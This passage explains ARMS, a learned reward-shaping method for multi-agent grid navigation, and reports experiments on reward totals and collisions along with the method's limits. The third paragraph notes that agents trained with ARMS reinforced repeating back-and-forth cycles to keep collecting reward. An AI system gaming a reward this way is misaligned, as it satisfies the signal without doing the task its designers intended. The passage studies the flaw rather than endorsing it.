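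ARMS trains a neural network on pairs of 16-step segments so that the segment with more original reward tends to receive more of the new reward. Training does not guarantee this order, and even a reward that ranks short segments correctly may rank whole episodes wrongly. The network's only inputs are the agent's local surroundings and action, so it cannot distinguish situations that look the same to the agent.

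Abboud and Gal tested ARMS on agents that travel to a series of destinations on a 20 by 20 grid. When rewards were delivered every 20 steps, 16 independent learners earned a total original reward of 2,156 with ARMS, 1,307 with a distance-based potential and 1,213 without shaping. The distance measure ignored obstacles, which filled 30 per cent of the map, so this was a weak test of hand-written potentials.

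ARMS sometimes reinforced repeating cycles because agents could keep earning the original reward by moving back and forth along their route. A reward that perfectly preserved the original ranking would have the same flaw. With little exploration, the 16 agents trained with ARMS reached a combined average of about half a destination in 256 steps. More exploration raised this to about eight.

With 32 agents on new maps, ARMS reduced collisions to 4.3 per step, compared with 6.6 for the distance-based potential and 7.8 without shaping. This is useful evidence about agents that get in one another's way, but it does not show that ARMS can fix a bad equilibrium. In the beach problem with local rewards, even a perfect ranking could not make the best arrangement stable.
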